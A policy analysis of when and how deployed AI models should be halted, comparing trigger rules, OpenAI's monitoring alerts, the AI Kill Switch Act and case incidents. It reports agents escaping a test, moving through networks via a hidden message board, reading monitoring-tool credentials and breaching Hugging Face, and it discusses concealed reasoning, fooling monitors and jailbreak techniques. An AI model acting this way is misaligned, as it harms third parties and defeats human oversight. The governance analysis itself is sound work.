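- the bypass becomes much more dangerous in combination with others

A floor makes it harder for a company to justify lowering a serious grade. Companies may be tempted to do so, since the drug recall data suggest that companies under commercial pressure skip recalls when they have a choice. But the draft does not require an outsider to do the scoring, which involves judging how much a bypass helps an expert. A reluctant company could choose low scores and avoid a serious grade without having to lower the total.

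Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. A bypass that produced the same output today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the model would provide no uplift.

By that reasoning, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that eight other models could reproduce its results. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale. Officials who saw the bypass as a sign that Fable 5's safeguards were weak in general would have had to argue for a higher grade, because the axes measure what a technique has unlocked, not what it suggests about undiscovered techniques.

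CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed a rival set of axes: how many kinds of request the bypass works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people can reproduce it, and its depth, meaning whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. CNAS wanted two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and assess it. That would take the grading away from a company with a product to protect, although the Fable 5 dispute shows that people may distrust the government's motives too.

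CNAS also listed responses in order of increasing strength: patching the bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access. It did not say which assessment should lead to which response.

A grade alone can't settle that question, because it covers only part of the decision rule. The CJS axes help to estimate h, the harm a halt would prevent. They don't cover c, what users would lose, or most of a, the share of the harm that a partial measure would remove. A CJS-4 bypass that engineers can block within an hour may call for a shorter halt than a CJS-3 bypass that nobody knows how to repair.

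### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

Unlike OpenAI's policies for public models, its August 2026 rule on suspicious activity links a particular alarm to a pause. OpenAI describes a system in which detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it works. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive a highest-priority alert. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

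The monitoring system itself may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert, so a model could keep running for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and for tests in which models at least as capable as its Sol use tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, but did not say whether this would include customers' use after release. Forlini reports that staff would pause a training run or an evaluation, which is far narrower than halting a public model.

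The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as most regulators outside the United States did with the 737 MAX. Staff can also use the 30 minutes to dismiss false alarms before they do any harm. In the earlier base-rate example, only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (8.7%) were real attacks. If staff dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms in time and never dismissed a real one, they would pause about 195 times, and 49% of the pauses would be justified. If they could dismiss only half of the false alarms, 16% of the pauses would be justified.

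Staff may also dismiss a real alarm. Forlini cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Innocent-looking reasoning could therefore mislead both the automated investigators and the people who check their work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

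A strict default makes sense for research, where a mistaken pause delays one piece of work and mostly affects the company. The same rule applied to a public model would interrupt every customer whenever staff needed more than 30 minutes to explain an alarm. OpenAI would also need a test for resuming, because its account of the rule covers when staff pause an activity but not what they must show before restarting it.

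### What would count as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give the U.S. secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explicit power to order a halt. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill applies to an AI system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore release a very dangerous model and remain exempt until the year after its sales reached $500 million. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research, which would close part of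 that gap. The secretary would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and then every year.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Outside testing, four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
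- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Most of this list concerns AI systems that misbehave on their own, so it fits poorly with failures caused by people, such as a bypass, a theft of weights or an intrusion into the developer's servers. A bypassed model usually does what its user asked, so calling the result a loss of control would stretch the definition. The damage clause might cover a bypass, but only after at least ten deaths or $100 million of losses.

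The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 case. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Ted Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut the model down. But nobody has publicly reported an attack that used Amazon's bypass, so the secretary would have struggled to identify a covered incident and would probably have had no power under the bill to stop Fable 5.

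The sponsors' other example, the attack on Hugging Face, is a closer fit, but OpenAI could argue that it was exempt. The bill excludes "structured testing", and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The government could reply that testing ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Congress could prevent this dispute by specifying that the exemption ends when a system affects anything outside the test.

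The definition is otherwise broad enough to cover a model hiding one trivial action from a monitor, even if this harms nobody. The main protection against overreaction is that the secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

### From the order to the appeal

Before any incident, a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The government would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

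When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a graduated framework that companies apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. Its measures include slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending service, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues recommended much the same steps in 2023. The secretary would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the secretary would not have to adopt the framework, so the final rules might not require a company to keep a fallback ready.

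An order could require anything from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and technical records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Government investigators would verify its compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and no answer would count as a refusal. A company could therefore be offline for a week and receive no explanation. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

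Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable if the danger is real, since attackers would otherwise have several more days to act. Treating silence as refusal is harder to defend, because it gives busy officials an easy way to avoid explaining a weak decision and leaves a court with less reasoning to examine.

Companies that broke the general requirements could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and those that disobeyed an order could face up to $20 million a day. Even the larger penalty might not stop a developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, which takes in $100 million a day and could, in principle, pay the penalty and keep selling. But the government could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

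As introduced, the bill has no expiry date for an order and no test for restoring service, so even a justified order could cause trouble. If a company repairs the fault on the fourth day, the 48 hours for a petition will have passed, and the bill gives the company no other formal way to ask the secretary to lift the order. It could go to court, but the judges would review whether the original order was lawful, not whether the repair works. The suspensions of aircraft and infant formula ended much more clearly because regulators had specified what the company had to fix.

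A better version could make each order lapse after a few days unless the secretary renewed it with written reasons. It could also require the secretary to list the conditions for bringing the model back, and allow the company to present new evidence at any time.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters emphasise the technical requirement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes, which let cars go fast, and predicted that companies with reliable controls would win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, welcomed the bill but wanted Congress to go further.

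Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll is weak evidence of support for the whole bill, because voters who want that ability may not want the secretary of homeland security to control it.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". His description fits the graduated framework better than the power to issue orders, which applies only after an incident. Requiring an incident protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it could delay a halt until after the worst harm, which is most serious when that harm is irreversible.

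Unlike the Atlantic Council's proposed test, the bill does not require the harm to be ongoing, so an order could be based on an incident that had already ended. Suspending a model that is no longer dangerous prevents no harm, but officials may reasonably want time to confirm that the danger has passed.

In August, Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

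### Other proposals in Congress

Three more proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models, as the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. By early December 2026, none had become law.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published another draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would have overridden some state laws.

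| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | An order after a covered incident | The order stays in force during an appeal |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | The new regulator could block it | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | The new regulator could block it | Advanced models would need approval before release |
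| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The new regulator could block it | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Anthropic's draft | A court would have to agree that catastrophe was imminent | Evaluators would need no licence |

Schiff proposes requiring approval before release, which has the advantage that nobody yet depends on the model. Approval can't replace a power to halt a model, because attackers may find a way around its safeguards months later. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend, which would give companies a reason to stop a dangerous model. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

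Anthropic's draft and the Kill Switch Act differ most over when the model must stop. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court first, which protects users from a mistaken halt but leaves the service running in the meantime. Under the Kill Switch Act, the model stops before the company can argue its case.

In the earlier worked example, a real attack does $10 million of harm an hour and a halt costs $0.5 million an hour. If a court took a day to decide, waiting for its decision during a real attack would cost $228 million more than halting immediately. If there was no attack and the company halted for a week while waiting for the secretary's answer, the mistaken halt would cost $84 million. Halting first is therefore better when the probability of a real attack is above about 27%. If the secretary had to answer within a day, the mistaken halt would cost only $12 million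 and the threshold would fall to 5%. A faster appeal would therefore make a power to halt first much easier to justify.

The calculation assumes that the company has no good partial measure to use while the court decides. If the company could restrict the dangerous capability for a day, waiting for a judge would do far less harm.

### European powers and Californian reports

The European Union gained powers in August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to the August article from Lieu's office. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". This standard gives officials much more discretion than the Kill Switch Act's list of incidents. It could cover a bypass or a theft of weights, but companies can't easily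 predict when the Commission would act.

A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $36.5 billion, 3% is about $1.1 billion, which equals about 55 days of the maximum penalty under the American bill.

The Commission can first hold a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the company's promises binding and close the case. Anthropic regained permission to offer Fable 5 in a similar way, but the Act provides for this process in advance. The Commission's power to suspend a model covers only the European market, so the model would stay available elsewhere unless the company chose to stop it everywhere.

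California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies on reporting rather than suspension. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. A report that arrives after two weeks is too late to help officials decide whether to halt a model, but it could help fill the gap in evidence on incidents in which a company kept its model running.

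The law also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has published one. Companies that break their framework's commitments can face financial penalties. This makes safety promises easier to enforce but may discourage precise ones. A company that promises to halt a model within an hour of a defined event could pay a penalty if it takes longer, while one that promises only to respond appropriately takes much less risk. Lawmakers could remove this advantage of vague promises by requiring every large developer to state what would make it stop a public model, who would decide, and what it would have to show before restarting.

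## Automatic, discretionary and mixed rules applied to the same incidents

A developer can choose an automatic rule, a discretionary rule, or a mixed rule, under which a short halt starts automatically and the developer then decides whether to extend it. Stock exchanges mostly halt trading automatically, and manufacturers mostly recall products at their own discretion, but both work under conditions that AI developers only partly share.

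### Where markets and recalls stop being a guide

People argue about how severe a bypass is, but not about whether a share index has fallen 7%, which everyone can see. CNAS contrasted two descriptions of the bypass behind the Fable 5 halt. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. Because someone has to grade severity, even an automatic rule based on it leaves some discretion. This favours either a discretionary rule or a trigger that people can observe directly, such as a blackout.

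American market-wide trading halts now last 15 minutes unless the index falls 20%, so exchanges can tolerate a mistaken one. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. The risk of a mistaken halt that long is a strong reason not to let a formula decide how long a halt lasts, but a much weaker reason not to let a formula start one, provided that a person must soon decide whether it continues.

The risk of abuse counts against automatic triggers, especially those that require little evidence. Finding a bypass may take only a few hours, and anyone who finds one can report it to shut down a competitor's model, whereas forcing a trading halt by pushing the S&P 500 down 7% would take an enormous amount of money.

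Investors mostly waited when European exchanges interrupted trading, whereas users and attackers can switch to another AI model within minutes. Switching reduces both the disruption a halt causes and the harm it prevents, by amounts that depend on what the other models can do. No trigger inside one company measures what those models can do, which is a reason to give the decision to someone who can test several companies' models. If the same bypass works on all of them, there is a reason to give it to a government or a shared body, because one company's halt would mostly send attackers to its competitors.

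A developer can stop a served model for every customer within hours and restart it later, whereas recalled cars can stay on the road for years. An early halt therefore does little harm if staff soon find that the alarm was false, which is a reason to make short halts automatic. Internal copies can be harder to find. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff reported on 23 July 2026 that they had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the break-in, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

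The recall studies' findings about human decisions are the ones that apply best to AI models. Managers hesitated when they did not know a defect's cause, and drug companies under commercial pressure seem to have skipped recalls when they had a choice. The temptation to wait or do nothing remains even when a product can be switched off quickly.

### Five rules, stated exactly

| Rule | What starts a halt | What ends it |
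|---|---|---|
| Any-bypass rule | Two testers get a forbidden answer with the same technique | Testers can no longer reproduce it |
| Severity rule | A grade of CJS-3 or CJS-4, or confirmed serious harm | The grade drops below CJS-3 and the harm has stopped |
| Developer's discretion | The chief executive or a named deputy decides | The same person decides |
| Government's discretion | A named official orders it | The same official lifts the order |
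| Mixed rule | A warning that staff cannot disprove within 30 minutes | 24 hours pass, unless a named body extends the halt |

The CJS grades come from Anthropic's draft scale for bypasses. Serious harm here means a death, at least $100 million of damage, or disruption of critical infrastructure. It counts as confirmed once investigators have traced it to the model.

Under the mixed rule, the warning must concern serious harm, a breach of a critical security boundary (such as customers seeing each other's data), or a bypass provisionally graded CJS-3 or higher. The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's rule for its own research. The halt applies where the failure arose, whether in the public service or in a set of internal runs. Staff can end it early if they repair the fault or disprove the warning.

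The developer and the government appoint the members of the named body in advance, choosing experts who have no stake in the developer or its competitors. The body can extend a halt by up to a week at a time. Each time, it must explain in writing why the danger persists and what the developer has to fix.

In this comparison, each rule operates alone, so nobody can call a halt under the any-bypass or severity rule unless that rule's trigger has occurred. Officials and developers using discretion can choose a partial measure instead of a full halt, and so can the named body when it reviews a halt.

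### Six incidents under each rule

Two hypothetical incidents cover dangers that the real ones did not involve. In one, thieves finish copying a leading model's weights before anyone notices. In the other, criminals use a universal bypass to make a model attack a power grid, and blackouts have begun. No other available model could carry out the attack, and the criminals open new accounts as fast as the developer bans the old ones.

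| Incident and best response | Any bypass | High severity | Developer | Government | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leak, 2023: stop ChatGPT | Missed alarm; exposed users pay | Missed alarm; exposed users pay | Correct, after about nine hours | Missed alarm; Italy acted ten days later | Correct, about as fast |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025: ban accounts | False alarm, perhaps for weeks; customers pay | Correct if the grade is below CJS-3 | Correct | Probably correct | False alarm for up to a day; customers pay |
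| Fable 5 bypass, 2026: partial measure | False alarm from the start; customers pay | Correct if the grade is CJS-0 | Correct | False alarm for 19 days; customers and Anthropic pay | False alarm for up to a day; customers pay |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026: stop internal runs | Missed alarm; Hugging Face pays | Missed alarm; Hugging Face pays | Missed alarm for 23 days; Hugging Face pays | Missed alarm; Hugging Face pays | Correct, if the body extends it; OpenAI pays |
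| Stolen weights: no public halt | Correct | Correct | Correct | Possible false alarm; customers pay | False alarm for up to a day; customers pay |
| Attack on a power grid: halt | Correct | Correct, once investigators confirm the harm | Probably correct, after trying milder steps | Correct, after hours | Correct, soonest |

*Verdicts apply the decision rule to the public evidence. A halt counts as a false alarm if it cost more than the harm it could prevent.*

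In the power-grid case, the rules differ mainly in speed. According to Anthropic's side, 4 hours and 21 minutes passed in June 2026 between the government's first call and its written order. If damage accrued at $10 million an hour, as in the earlier worked example, replacing that wait with a 30-minute check would prevent nearly $40 million of damage.

A developer could act even faster, but its first step might be milder than a halt. Anthropic has promised to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity of a bypass that attackers are using against power grids or banks, but it has not promised to halt the model.

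Confirming that a model was responsible for an attack can take longer than the attack itself. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face reported the July break-in to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. The companies matched their evidence only on 20 July, a week after the last intrusion into Hugging Face that OpenAI lists. Even a severity rule that counted this break-in as serious harm would have triggered a halt too late.

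OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another internal team had noticed an agent using the board a month earlier.

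The mixed rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. Staff thought the activity unimportant, but the alert was accurate, so they could not have shown that it was false. But a one-day pause would have achieved little by itself. After the server that hosted the message board failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and closed one of the routes the agents had used. Within two days the agents were reaching the internet again. The named body would have had to keep the test stopped until engineers understood what the agents were doing.

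The same incident shows why a rule has to specify which copies of a model it stops. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but the copies that took part in the break-in ran without classifiers and with weaker safeguards. A rule that halted GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would have cut off customers whose version had its normal protections.

Neither purely automatic rule covers the ChatGPT leak, because the leak involved no bypass and did no harm on the scale of a death or a blackout. If the severity rule were widened to cover any confirmed leak or break-in, it would apply to ChatGPT in 2023 and, though late, to OpenAI's agents. It would also have halted Claude for everyone in September 2025, when banning the spies' accounts was probably enough.

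The any-bypass rule would have made Fable 5 nearly impossible to offer. CNAS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks by agents. AISI found a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. If a model ran for six hours before each halt and every repair took two weeks, it would be available less than 2% of the time. Most testers are slower than AISI, but only two have to succeed to trigger a halt.

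On the day of the Fable 5 order, Anthropic argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a fair objection to the any-bypass rule, but a weaker one to the officials' case for the order, because they said they were worried about the unusual abilities of one underlying model.

The mixed rule produces the most false alarms across the six incidents, although none has to last more than a day. Even a one-day halt can matter to people defending themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight the July attack with Anthropic's Opus. Halting Opus that week would have taken a tool away from the victim.

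The comparison helps show how each rule fails, but ranking the rules by how many verdicts they got right would be misleading. Anyone who writes a rule after the incidents can fit it to them, and the mixed rule's 24-hour period and list of warnings benefit from that hindsight. Developer's discretion also looks good partly because companies supplied most of the public evidence about their own decisions.

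### Setting off the trigger on purpose

Under the any-bypass rule, someone who wants to shut down a model needs only a bypass that others can repeat. In February 2026, AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that uses a model's responses to improve an attack and requires no access to the model's weights. CNAS says it has made bypasses easier to find. A competitor could use such a technique to interrupt a rival's service, and a criminal could threaten to do so unless the developer paid.

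The severity rule is harder to abuse. On the scale Anthropic drafted, a bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is always CJS-0, so a troublemaker has to find something dangerous. But publicity also raises the score, so someone with a moderately serious bypass could increase its score by posting it online, which would also make it available to real attackers.

Faked alarms lower the chance that any given alarm is real. If there were no other false alarms, automatic halts would remain worthwhile at the worked example's 5% threshold with up to 19 fakes for every real attack. The threshold rises to 47.5% when a good partial measure is available, and slightly more than one fake for every real attack would then be enough to make automatic halts no longer worthwhile.

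People who report a bypass honestly can still have interests of their own. Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described Amazon as both a major investor in Anthropic and a rival. Nothing public shows that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn. A developer can avoid guessing at motives by making a halt depend on independent testers, who reproduce the bypass and try it on other companies' models. Testing takes time, so the developer may need to restrict the affected capability in the meantime.

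Attackers can also try to keep a trigger from going off. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they switched the tool off, but an agent with such credentials might be able to. METR (2026) found that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A developer that relies on an automatic trigger should treat a silent detector as a warning and keep the trigger's controls away from the systems being monitored.

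### What pressure does to judgement

As in markets, discretion lets a person act on facts that no trigger covers, and it gives attackers less to plan around. Its weaknesses come from who makes the decision and what that person stands to lose.

Most of the harm from an attack falls on third parties, and liability and insurance could move only some of that cost to the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that the insurers and the company could not pay. The developer therefore has too little reason to halt in the cases where a missed alarm would do the most harm.

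Officials don't lose sales when a model is halted, but they may have political reasons to act. In August 2026 a federal court largely sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, ruling that the government's actions in their dispute were retaliatory and violated the company's right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. The litigation doesn't concern the Fable 5 order, so it can't establish why officials issued that order, but it shows that even judges find it hard to distinguish a security decision from retaliation.

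The suspicion can affect what companies say. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its position on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". A company that expects punishment for discussing danger has a reason to say less about it, even though officials need that information to decide well. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

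An independent decider partly answers both objections because it has no sales to protect and no election to win, but it needs enough access to judge the evidence. The Decoder reported that METR's list of what outside investigators need after an incident includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. Nobody can finish such an investigation in 24 hours. But a panel could check logs to see whether anyone has used a bypass, and Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses.

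An independent panel may be biased toward extending halts, because the public will blame it if an attack follows the end of a halt, while customers who lose a week of work may never learn who is on it. Requiring written reasons helps, especially if the panel must estimate how much each extension harms users and later publish how its decisions turned out.

### What fear of a trigger does to reporting

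The best argument for an automatic rule is that nobody needs the courage to order a halt. The rule works even if the chief executive is asleep or the cause is still unknown. If all developers adopt the same trigger, none has to wait for a competitor to halt first, as carmakers seem tempted to do with recalls.

OpenAI is moving towards this in its own research by building a system that automatically ends a test if staff do not answer an urgent alert. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so it is weaker evidence than detecting an unfamiliar attack would be.

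An automatic halt can also discourage the reports it depends on. Zhang and colleagues point out that, under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does less to reassure an engineer whose report would shut down the company's main product.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Under it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. These lines are based on a model's abilities, but a developer could use the same structure for incidents. Reaching a yellow line would automatically block one capability, and crossing a red line would start a halt.

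Such graded measures make false alarms less disruptive, so there is also less to gain from faking one. But attackers learn from the first restriction that a halt may follow, much as investors learned from China's 15-minute trading halts that a longer closure might. The danger is greatest when the partial measure leaves the bypass usable, because attackers may rush to use it before the halt. Blocking the affected capability first gives them less reason to rush than slowing everyone's access does.

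Graded measures can also make the end of a halt safer. If the named body fails to meet within 24 hours, the mixed rule restores service even during a real attack, and attackers who know the timetable can wait until then. In the worked example, each hour of service restored by mistake does as much harm as 19 hours of needless halt. When the 24 hours run out, the rule could instead restore access for most customers and keep the dangerous capability blocked.

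Governments can reduce the harm under any of the rules by helping likely targets defend themselves, as CNAS recommends. If a power company has isolated its control systems, for example, everyone has more time to decide whether to halt the model.

Drills would expose problems that are hard to see in a written rule, as the exchanges' rehearsals did. An AI developer could practise stopping every copy of one model, including those that partners host and those in its own research systems. Such a drill might have found the copy that OpenAI missed until 29 July. It could also include a fake report, to measure how long people take to recognise it, and a night-time call to the named body, to see whether enough members answer.
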